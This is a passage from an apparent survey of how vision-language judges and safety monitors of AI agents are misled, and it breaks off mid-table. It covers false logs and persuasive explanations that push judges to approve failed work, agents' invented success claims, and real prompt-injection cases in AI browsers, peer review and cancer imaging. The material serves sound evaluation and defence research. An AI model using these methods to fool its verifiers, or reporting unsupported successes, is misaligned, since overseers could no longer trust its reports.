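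They compared it with VeriCUA, which uses the same model but looks for evidence itself. VeriCUA first finds out which apps and databases the machine has, then turns the request into a list of requirements. It checks them through the screen or with code, choosing each check based on what it has already found. One reading of a saved file or another lasting record can confirm a requirement, but VeriCUA marks a requirement as unmet only after two separate readings contradict it. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not to confirm anything. When the evidence is insufficient, VeriCUA gives no verdict, which the researchers count as a rejection.

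| Environment | False acceptance, simple judge | False acceptance, VeriCUA | Successes passed, simple judge | Successes passed, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

VeriCUA cut false acceptance by at least half in every environment, partly because it could abstain. On AndroidWorld, a version that could inspect only the screen wrongly passed three of 41 failed runs, the same number as the full version. But it reached a verdict on just 45% of the runs and passed only 57.6% of the successful ones. Reading files and databases therefore helped VeriCUA recognize successes, while the strict rules for evidence were enough to keep false acceptance low. AndroidWorld had only about 40 failed runs, so the difference there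 between VeriCUA and the simple judge is about three runs.

The official checks also make mistakes. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, and Sun and colleagues found that the benchmark was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false acceptance rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The simple judge's rate implies that it passed 56 of the 201 runs marked as failures. If those included the same 18, its corrected rate would still be about 21%.

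A stronger model improves a one-call judge only slightly across all runs, but much more on hard ones. In a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, a one-call judge that reads the last few screenshots was right 87.0% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 89.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hard runs in that set, its accuracy was 57.0% and 69.7%, respectively. VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash was right on 87.2% of the full set and 70.4% of the hard runs. When VeriCUA has only a recording to examine, its advantage over a good one-call judge is therefore mostly limited to hard runs.

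### When most runs fail

The OSWorld figures can be used to estimate how far to trust an approval. Let s be the share of runs that truly succeed, r the share of successes that the judge passes (its recall), and f its false acceptance rate. Then

share of approvals that are correct = r·s ÷ [r·s + f·(1 − s)]

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 200. The simple judge approves 75.0% of the 200 successes (150 runs) and 27.9% of the 800 failures (about 223 runs), so only about 40% of its 373 approvals are correct.

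| Runs that truly succeed | Correct approvals, simple judge | Correct approvals, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 56% |
| 44.3% (measured on OSWorld) | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 91% | 95% |

A success rate of one in five is realistic for difficult work; the best agent in WindowsWorld completed 20.4% of its tasks. On ScienceBoard, where agents succeeded 23.7% of the time, 42.9% of the simple judge's approvals were correct, so a developer who used those approvals to choose training examples would collect more failures than successes.

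### Choosing screenshots for each requirement

A long run can produce dozens of screenshots, and only one may show the mistake. A judge may not receive that screenshot if it is given only the last few, and may overlook it if given all of them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called the Universal Verifier.

The system first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's work can't influence them. One of its test tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and then buy it on Amazon. Identifying the product and buying it are separate criteria. A model scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the few that score highest for each, preferring later screenshots when scores are tied. The magazine page is therefore still available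 for judging the first criterion, even though the run ends on Amazon.

The Universal Verifier then grades the criteria twice, once from the record of the agent's actions and once with the chosen screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence. The system also looks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a product to the cart when they only wanted to compare delivery times.

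Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on web tasks. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge receives the record of actions and the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole, but not the final answer. The table gives false acceptance and false rejection rates against human labels.

| Judge | Model | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs |
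|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model reduced false acceptance but increased false rejection. On the 140 runs, the upgraded WebJudge wrongly passed only 7% of failures but rejected more than half of the successes. The Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors on those runs. But it was developed on them, so the 8% from the other set is a better estimate of its false acceptance rate than the 1%.

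The Universal Verifier paper attributes this advantage to the choice of screenshots, but its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice. The verifier also has better criteria, a second round of grading and a separate step for the final verdict. The paper reports that better criteria alone produced about half of the gains in kappa during development.

The human labels for the 106 runs also need care, because people gave them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. People changed their minds about whether a run had succeeded in 34 cases, 31 of them from success to failure. Judged by their earlier labels, the system rejected 62% of successes instead of 35%, while its false acceptance rate was about the same (5% and 4%).

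The changes could mean that the system persuaded people or that it corrected them, but the examples mostly suggest correction. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. People can also accept work because it looks careful, so human labels aren't a perfect standard even when the evidence is on the screen.

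### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call a judge's tendency to approve flawed work "agreement bias". They tested models as judges on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. The judges received every screenshot and action from each run. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmarks' coded checks, after fixing errors in the VisualWebArena checks.

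| Judge | False acceptance | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 86% |

Taking a majority vote over eight answers helped little. On VisualWebArena, it raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 47% to 48%. Voting doesn't correct a judge that gives the wrong verdict most of the time on a particular run. The choice of labels mattered more. The judges could normally answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and the researchers counted the last two as rejections. When they removed "partial success", the share of failures detected fell to 36%. A company that asks its judge for a plain yes or no may get more false approvals.

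A high false acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a judge prefers to agree. A judge with poor vision would also approve too many runs, because it would miss the mistakes that should lead it to reject them. A two-step procedure gives better evidence. The model first describes how people normally do that kind of task, then judges the run. This lowered GPT-4.1 mini's false acceptance rate from 60% to 35%, so the model evidently had useful knowledge that it hadn't applied. Andrade and colleagues add that many of the remaining errors come from weaknesses in combining vision and language.

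Some judges showed the opposite bias. With GPT-5.2, both of the older web judges rejected successes far more often than they accepted failures on the 140-run set. On AndroidWorld and ScienceBoard, the simple judge in the VeriCUA study also rejected a larger share of successes than the share of failures it accepted. That judge received one screenshot, whereas the judges in the table received the whole run. A long series of sensible-looking actions may make failed work more convincing, but the studies also used different models and prompts, so this comparison can't establish that.

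Judges also missed more failures when the runs came from stronger agents. The base-rate table uses fixed error rates for the judge, so it probably overstates how much more reliable approvals become as agents improve.

### What causes the errors

In WindowsWorld, overlapping windows can lead the judge to accept steps it shouldn't and reject steps the agent completed. It sometimes passes a step because the record of actions suggests success, even though another window hides the program. It also fails completed steps when the result disappears because the agent minimizes or switches windows. Li and colleagues attribute most disagreements to such visual ambiguity, but text also contributes to the false acceptances, because the judge relies on the written record for what it can't see.

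A judge can also lack the screenshot that shows the error, or have it and fail to use it. In one phone task from the VeriCUA study, the agent chose a park and reported it convincingly. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of three judges still passed the run. Other errors are visible but tiny, as when an agent in OpenComputer typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, and the sheet looked almost right.

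Better vision can't help when no screenshot shows the result. A terminal window displays only part of its log, so an error message may have scrolled out of view. In another VeriCUA case, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three. The simple judge and a code check written by a model both passed the run, but the phone's media store contained all three clips.

Judges make some errors because they trust the agent's account. One agent reported that a captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, while the page on its screen showed 2.8%. The Universal Verifier found about 0.8 to 1.1 such false or unsupported claims per run by Fara-7B, a small open agent, and 0.4 to 0.5 per run by GPT-5. Judges that read agents' reports will encounter such claims often, even when nobody plants them.

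These examples show what can go wrong, but not how common each cause is. The simple judge in the VeriCUA study received no text from the agent and still passed 15% to 28% of failures, so a judge can make many errors without reading the agent's account. The Andrade study also suggests this, because its judges didn't receive the agents' reasoning. But they did receive the actions, including the final one, which declares the task complete and contains any answer. In one case, a judge approved an answer that nothing in the run supported.

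Comparing the two older web judges gives only a rough idea of how seeing an agent's answer affects a judge. When both used GPT-5.2, the one that received the answer had false acceptance rates of 10% and 28%, and the one that didn't had rates of 7% and 26%. But they also received different screenshots, and only WebJudge received the record of actions, so the small gap could be the result of larger effects that cancel out.

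Words on the screen or the judge's own language prior can mislead it even when it doesn't receive the agent's account. The error rates in these studies don't separate these causes from poor vision, so measuring the effect of written claims requires experiments that vary the text while keeping the images the same.

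## Judges shown written claims beside the images

Experimenters measure how much a written claim affects a judge by showing the judge the same frames several times and changing only the text beside them. For the failed payment, the judge would see the last screenshot alone, then with a log that records a success, then with a log that records a failure. The screenshot shows the error banner each time, so the judge should always reject the payment. If the judge approves it only when the log records a success, the log is probably the reason. Repeating the call without a log shows how often the verdict changes by chance.

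Researchers can test a judge for false acceptance by showing it failed work with text that claims success, and for false rejection by showing it good work with text that denies success. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) recounts how Khalifa and colleagues used this design on web agents, rewriting only the agent's reasoning and leaving its actions and observations unchanged. When the rewritten reasoning claimed progress the agent hadn't made, vision-language judges passed more failures.

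### Near misses in generated video

In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) tested judges of AI-generated video. A video agent plans a scene, calls a generator and asks a judge whether the clip shows what the user requested. Some systems also give the judge the agent's log, because it can show where a long job went wrong.

Xu's prompts ask for clips of two events in order, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and the judge has to decide whether the second event happens. To produce near misses, Xu asked for other clips in which the person does something else after the first event, such as holding the mug and looking out of the window. About a third of these clips showed the second event anyway, so Xu labeled every clip by eye and dropped the unclear ones. This left 50 clips with the second event and 59 without it.

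The table shows how often six judges accepted the clips when shown no text and when shown a false log. Clips of failures came with a false record that the event had happened, and clips of successes came with a record of a different action. Because of cost, GPT-5.5 judged only 67 of the clips and Claude Opus 5 only 26.

| Judge | Failures accepted, no text | Failures accepted, false log | Successes accepted, no text | Successes accepted, false log |
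|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 14% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |

The false log raised the three open judges' false acceptance rates from 7–19% to 78–90%. Telling the judges to use only the frames reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The two Qwen3 judges also rejected nearly every correct clip when the log contradicted it.

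A log misled the largest open judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, as easily as it misled the smaller ones, but other kinds of text misled it less. False narration raised its false acceptance rate to only 17% and false subtitles to 10%, compared with 47% and 54% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Xu suggests that models trust logs because they learn from records of agents at work that a tool's output is reliable. This explanation is plausible, but Xu didn't test it. A video generator's "success" message means only that the program finished, and the clip may still lack the event.

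The log in this experiment also falsely recorded that a check had found both events. A real check would be useful evidence, so a judge that relies on such a record isn't simply ignoring the frames. In a later experiment on 36 of the failures, Xu left that record out. Qwen3-VL-8B still accepted 72% of them, but Qwen3-VL-32B accepted only 25%, compared with 8% from the frames alone. The larger judge's 83% therefore seems to be due mostly to the supposed check.

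The log barely affected the closed judges. GPT-5.4 mini accepted about one more failure out of 59, and the other two accepted the same share with the log as without it. Better vision explains little of this, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 were about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B when shown no text.

The result for Opus 5 is weak evidence, however, because its sample had only ten failures. Opus 5 accepted one of them both with and without the log. Even if the log changed none of its nine correct rejections, the true rate of such changes could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

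Other kinds of text did affect closed judges. False subtitles raised GPT-5.4 mini's false acceptance rate from 12% to 27%. In another test, the judges had to decide whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. Opus 5 accepted all 17 matching pairs without a note, but only 13 with a false note that the agent had recast the part. Xu nevertheless describes Opus 5 as unmoved in this test.

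### Why near misses are easy to tip

Xu explains the false acceptances with a simple model. The frames alone give a judge a visual score ℓ, which is negative when they suggest that the event didn't happen. A supporting text adds a fixed amount w:

P(accept) = σ(ℓ + w), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

This closely resembles Barua and colleagues' formula, which also adds evidence from the text to evidence from the image. The table shows the effect of a text shift of 4 at different visual scores.

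| Visual score ℓ | Chance of acceptance, no text | Chance of acceptance, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 2% |
| −4 | 2% | 50% |
| −2 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

The increase is largest when ℓ = −w/2, which is −2 here. A clip of someone lifting the mug without drinking might score −2, and the judge will usually accept it when shown the log. If the person never touches the mug, the score might be −8, and the judge will almost certainly reject the clip whatever the log contains.

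Xu compared the near misses with real videos of ordinary actions. Each clip showed one action, such as applying eye makeup, and the judges had to say whether it showed a similar one, such as applying lipstick. A log that supported the wrong action raised false acceptance from 10–15% to only 16–35%. This fits the model if the judges could clearly see which action the video showed.

The model explains false rejections less well. When the action in the log differed from the one in the video, the judges' acceptance of correct real videos fell from 80–89% to 10–21%, even if the two actions had nothing in common. If these videos were as clear as the model requires, with scores around 8, a shift of −4 would still leave 98% of them accepted. Either a contradicting log has a much larger effect than a supporting one, or the videos' visual scores were lower than Xu assumes. Measuring the scores of individual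 clips could have shown which explanation is right, but Xu didn't do this.

### A lower threshold for approval

If text only adds a fixed amount to a judge's score, the judge should approve more answers, both right and wrong, without getting worse at telling them apart. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using questions about medical images, charts and photographs. They gave 14 judges 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, first alone and then each with an ordinary explanation that another model had written to support it.

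The explanations lowered the judges' average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The questions were hard for them, and they were right only 52% of the time when answering the questions themselves.

Cai and colleagues analyzed the results with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell wrong from correct answers from its general willingness to approve. Let R_w be the share of wrong answers that it rejects and R_c the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

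d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)
c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_c)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower c means it approves answers more readily.

The average rates show how this works.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
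| Ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they approved more of both. In Cai and colleagues' calculations for each judge, c fell by an average of 0.39, and the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional correct answers approved nearly made up for the additional wrong ones.

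A generic explanation that fitted any question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges stricter. They evidently checked whether the explanation supported the answer, but often failed to check the explanation against the image. Arguments written to be persuasive had about the same average effect as plain explanations.

Persuasive arguments led some judges to accept wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly themselves. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown alone, but only about 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument.

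### An honest agent in a repair loop

A false acceptance has further consequences when a system uses the verdict to decide what to do next. Many video agents make a new clip whenever the judge rejects the last one. Xu simulated this loop with 36 failed clips and up to four rounds. Each new attempt drew another labeled clip of the same scene, with an 85% chance that it showed the event. The first log contained only the plan and a record that the generator had run successfully, so it contained no false claim about the clip.

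The agent was a language model that could make a new clip, add narration or check its own work. Narration and self-checks used far fewer resources and might have satisfied the judge, but the agent chose to make a new clip in all 13 decisions. The final judged pass rate was still 100%, while the true pass rate was 28%. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, had accepted 26 of the 36 failures at the start, so the agent had no reason to repair them.

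No agent could have done better with this judge. If the judge accepts a share α₀ of the failures before any repair, those clips never enter the loop, and

true pass rate ≤ 1 − α₀

With α₀ at 72%, the limit is 28%. When the judge saw only the frames, α₀ fell to 14% and the true pass rate rose to 86%.

The 28% applies only to clips that began as failures. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 clips right on the first attempt. Of the other 40, about 11 would be repaired and about 29 would pass while still wrong. The judge would pass all 100 clips, but only about 71 would be correct.

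Errors can also pass from one judge to another. With the plain log, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25% of the failures. Xu then added the smaller judge's verdict on each clip to the log, as a system might if it ran a cheap check during the work and a more careful one at the end. The larger judge's false acceptance rate rose to 69%. Xu models this as

α_k = α + p(1 − α)α_(k−1)

where α_(k−1) is the earlier judge's false acceptance rate, α is the later judge's own rate, and p is the chance that the later judge adopts a mistaken approval it would otherwise have rejected. With 72% for the earlier judge and 8% for the later one, p comes to 92%. If we use the 25% that the larger judge accepted with the plain log as its own rate, p is about 81%. Either way, a second and better judge adds little protection if it can read the first one's verdict.

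### Robots that lose progress

Zhao and Yang tested whether logs affect judges of robot video in the same way. They used 240 short clips of robots handling objects. In half the clips the robot was making progress on its task, and in the other half it was losing progress. The judge saw up to 12 frames and had to say which was happening. Zhao and Yang then added one log sentence with a false claim that the robot was making progress.

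They compared this sentence with a neutral one of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames. The comparison is necessary because adding any text, or just asking again, can change a few verdicts.

Zhao and Yang also checked whether the judges were using the robot's movement. Of the 120 clips that showed progress, 97 came from the start of a recording, but only three of the other clips did. Clip length was also related to the correct answer. A judge could do well by using these clues instead of the movement, so Zhao and Yang also played the frames in reverse. A robot that pulls a cup away from a shelf should then appear to move it toward the shelf. For each judge, they kept only the clips that it judged correctly in both directions.

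The table covers clips in which the robot was losing progress and counts how many correct verdicts changed.

| Judge | Clips | Changed by false log | Changed by neutral sentence | Changed by asking again | Extra changes from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 35.2 points |

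Without the neutral sentence, Gemini's result would have looked nearly twice as bad, at 16.8%. All three effects are unlikely to be due to chance, although the 95% interval for Gemini is wide, from 3.3 to 16.3 points.

False reports of lost progress had an even stronger effect. On clips in which the robot was making progress, these reports changed verdicts more often than the neutral sentence did, by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini, 38.0 for Qwen and 56.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Zhao and Yang tried several false claims of success to find one that worked, they could change half of Qwen's correct verdicts but detected no effect on Gemini's.

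Zhao and Yang wrote the logs themselves, and they don't know how often real robot judges receive anything similar. Only one of the robot judges they cite receives text beyond the task instruction, and that text describes a simulator's state. Their results show what could happen if developers gave these judges the robot's own reports.

### Why some closed judges moved

False text can mislead closed models too. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model newer than the GPT models Xu tested, changed more than a third of its correct verdicts when shown the log. Cai and colleagues' results also differ from Xu's. When an explanation was present, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for their eight open judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of their six closed judges. It rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai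 and Huang (2026) found that GPT-5.1 answered only 7.9% of questions correctly when false text accompanied abnormal images.

Part of the difference could come from the task. Judging from a few frames whether a robot is getting closer to or further from its goal may leave a model less certain than judging whether someone drank from a mug. When Zhao and Yang looked only at the 56 clips that all three judges got right in both directions, which were probably easier, the extra changes shrank to 1.8 points for Gemini, 16.1 for Qwen and 21.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Xu's model predicts this for clearer images. The difficulty of the clips accounts for nearly all of Gemini's effect but leaves most of GPT-6.1 Sol's unexplained.

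Image detail probably matters less. Zhao and Yang used a low-detail setting, but Xu's frames were also small, at 336 pixels on the shorter side. Cai and colleagues tested nine judges with clean images and with images they had compressed or added noise to. Explanations made the judges reject wrong answers less often, by 16 points with the clean images and 18 to 19 points with the damaged ones. But compression and noise are different from lower resolution, which can make a small object disappear.

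Reasoning effort is harder to rule out. Zhao and Yang used minimal reasoning for Gemini, none for Qwen and low reasoning for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Cai and colleagues used the lowest setting available for each judge. Xu doesn't report the settings for the closed judges. If those judges reasoned at length, they may have had more chance to compare the log with the frames. When Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before the verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers, but a prompt to reason may work differently from a model's built-in reasoning mode.

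The wording of the prompts may explain more. Xu told the judge that it was a strict verifier and that the log was auxiliary material. Zhao and Yang's prompt included the log without describing its role, and their false sentence closely matched one of the two permitted answers. When they added a one-line warning that the log might be wrong, GPT-6.1 Sol changed only one of its correct verdicts, down from 32. The model could evidently judge those clips from the frames, so it may have relied on the log because nothing in the prompt suggested that it was unreliable.

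No study has tested the same closed judge with both sets of clips and both prompts, so the cause remains uncertain. A company can't rely on either result for its own judge and would have to test it with its actual instructions, reasoning setting and logs.

The type of evidence may matter too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges of software repairs, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, which read the changed code instead of images. Adding the agent's final message did not raise their false acceptance rate, possibly because a model can read code as directly as it reads the message. With images, by contrast, Barua and colleagues found that the text usually gives a model stronger evidence. The tasks and models differ too much to confirm this explanation.

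### A preference for the more detailed answer

Text can also sway a judge choosing between two answers to a question about an image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices with human preferences on two benchmarks. Removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy by less than five percentage points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs of answers when it was given the images and 65.5% when it wasn't.

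To find out what the judges were using instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then calculated

informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative

GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Random choice would have agreed 50% of the time, so GPT-4o systematically chose the more informative answer even when it was worse. Its bias, the difference between the two rates, was 59.0 points, compared with 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark.

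In one example, a model judged answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image doesn't show the name, but the model preferred an answer that gave one and claimed it was written on a bench. When the same model was given the question directly, it correctly answered that the name couldn't be determined from the image, so it had the necessary ability but didn't use it when judging.

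The benchmark's mix of pairs hid much of the problem. The more informative answer was worse in only 32% of the pairs, and a judge that favors detail does well on the rest. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the rest and 26.3% on the pairs where the more informative answer was worse, which gives 66.4% overall (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3). If the more informative answer were worse in half the pairs, the same judge would score 55.8%, only slightly better than chance.

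More informative answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the preference. When Zou and colleagues paired answers of nearly equal length, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers told the judges to consider depth and detail as well as accuracy, so some preference for informative answers follows from the instructions. But people using the same criteria preferred the other answer in these pairs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be less biased.

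Suppose a vision-language model is judging reports from two agents that each tried to make a payment, and the bank declined both attempts. One agent reports that it couldn't confirm the payment. The other reports that the payment went through and gives an amount, a time and an invented reference number. A judge that favors detail may choose the second report even though the error banner in the screenshot contradicts it.

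### Editing the image and keeping the text

Experimenters can also do the reverse and change the image while the text stays the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, started with a written line of reasoning that contained one false claim about an image, then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Their score is

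grounding score = share of verdicts that change after this edit − share that change when the image is only re-encoded

Lotfinia and colleagues' swap premium for X-rays has the same form. A low score is ambiguous, because a judge may keep its verdict if it ignores images or if it misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a test on the original image, where the judge must rate correct reasoning above reasoning with a false visual claim. A judge that ignored the image would do this at most half the time.

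Under their assumptions, the difference between the two results shows how much the score suffers from missed edits:

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − share that change after re-encoding

Averaged over four sets of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a detection rate of 0.87 and a grounding score of 0.70. Verdicts that changed after re-encoding account for about 0.03 of the 0.17 difference, and missed edits account for the other 0.14. On one set of 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim but had a grounding score of zero. A company that looked only at the grounding score would have concluded that this judge ignored images, although it used them in every case. The calculation assumes that a verdict depends on a single visual detail, which is more realistic for a number on a chart than for a long video.

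A judge can likewise be swayed by text and still use the image. Explanations made judges more willing to approve answers, but when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, judges became worse at separating wrong from correct answers in 40 of 44 comparisons, including those with explanations.

### Safety monitors and misleading signs

Some written claims are part of the scene, so a company can't withhold them from the judge the way it can withhold a log. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests models as safety monitors for robots in homes and factories, using 1,200 scenarios filmed from the robot's point of view. A sign, sticker or label is visible in 400 of them. The benchmark pairs each misleading sign with a truthful version, so it can measure how the words affect the model's judgment of the same physical situation.

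Misleading signs made all ten models worse. The most vulnerable models missed up to a third of the hazards. The more robust ones intervened too often in safe scenes, and comparisons between nearly identical scenarios showed that they often seemed robust because they raised alarms indiscriminately.

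## Evidence from real screens, documents and footage

Researchers created almost all the misleading text in the tests so far. Other evidence comes from reports of real attempts to mislead a model, flaws that security researchers found in products, official warnings, and studies of real web pages, photographs and footage. A disclosed flaw shows that a product people use can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many screens the product handled correctly or how many failures went unnoticed.

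### Disclosed flaws in AI browsers

An AI browser has a model that reads web pages and acts on them, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. Perplexity's Comet browser also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, report that Comet obeyed instructions in these screenshots, even when a person would hardly notice the words. They told Perplexity about the flaw on October 1, 2025, and published it three weeks later. They demonstrated the attack themselves and don't report any victims.

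This may not have involved the model's vision, although it looks like visual prompt injection. Comet's code isn't public, so Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether the model read the picture itself or received the words from separate text-recognition software. On the same day, they disclosed a flaw in another browser, Fellou. When a user asked Fellou to visit a page, it sent the page's visible text to its model, and that text could override the user's request. Fortune (2025) also reported both flaws. Chaikin and Sahib trace them to the browsers' failure to keep the user's words separate from the website's.

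OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar problem. According to Futurism's *Agent Grift*, a researcher got it to output a set phrase instead of summarizing a document. The demonstration doesn't establish whether Atlas read the instruction from the screen or from the document's underlying text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's efforts to find and fix such weaknesses before attackers use them. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. This suggests OpenAI has seen real attacks, but it doesn't show how common they are.

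### Official warnings and searches of the web

The American security agencies NSA (2026) and CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with their Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models they use, and gives the example of a phishing email that leads an agent to download malware. The example describes a possible attack and involves the text of an email, not an image.

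In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The earlier invented example assumed one in 10,000. At the measured rate, an agent that visits 100 pages a day would meet such a page about once every three and a half years. The true rate could be higher because the search missed unfamiliar phrases, and an agent's browsing may differ from a random sample of the web.

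Most of these instructions would never appear in a screenshot. After adding two more sources, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions, about 70% in parts of a page that browsers don't display. They checked the rest in a browser and found 236 in plain view and 2,703 hidden from people. Another 1,669 had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. It is uncertain how many a model could read from a screenshot, because models may detect writing that people overlook, as happened with Comet. The search also covered only text and code, so it couldn't find words inside pictures.

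Some of the instructions asked AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and others tried to expose automated visitors, so many of them weren't attacks. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the instructions worked 81 times (1.6%). The success rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed ones.

Google also searched the text of public web pages, excluding most social media, and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages behind this figure.

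### Hidden text aimed at automated reviewers

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favorable reviews. The study rejects the defense that such instructions can catch reviewers who use AI without permission, because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. These incidents show that authors tried to influence AI reviews, but not that they succeeded.

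Similar attempts occur in hiring and advertising. Khodayari and colleagues found web pages with instructions that promote job candidates to automated screening systems. They also found employers using instructions in application forms to detect applicants who rely on AI. In March 2026, Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported attacks on live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, these included what Unit 42 called the first observed case of someone using such instructions to evade an AI ad reviewer. Like the judge in the payment example, an ad reviewer decides whether to approve something another party has submitted.

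We learn little about vision from the manuscripts because their instructions were in the file, where text-extraction software could pass them to a model even though a reader wouldn't notice them. Better vision wouldn't solve that problem. A model that receives only a scan or screenshot can still read visible text, but the manuscript and hiring cases don't show how often it would obey that text, or how well it would check a receipt or an identity card. DecoyBench found the opposite of the manuscript problem, in which people can read text that models miss.

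### Cancer images and surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes 594 simulated attacks that instructed models to overlook cancer in real medical images. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included scans, skin photographs and tissue slides.

| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
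|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
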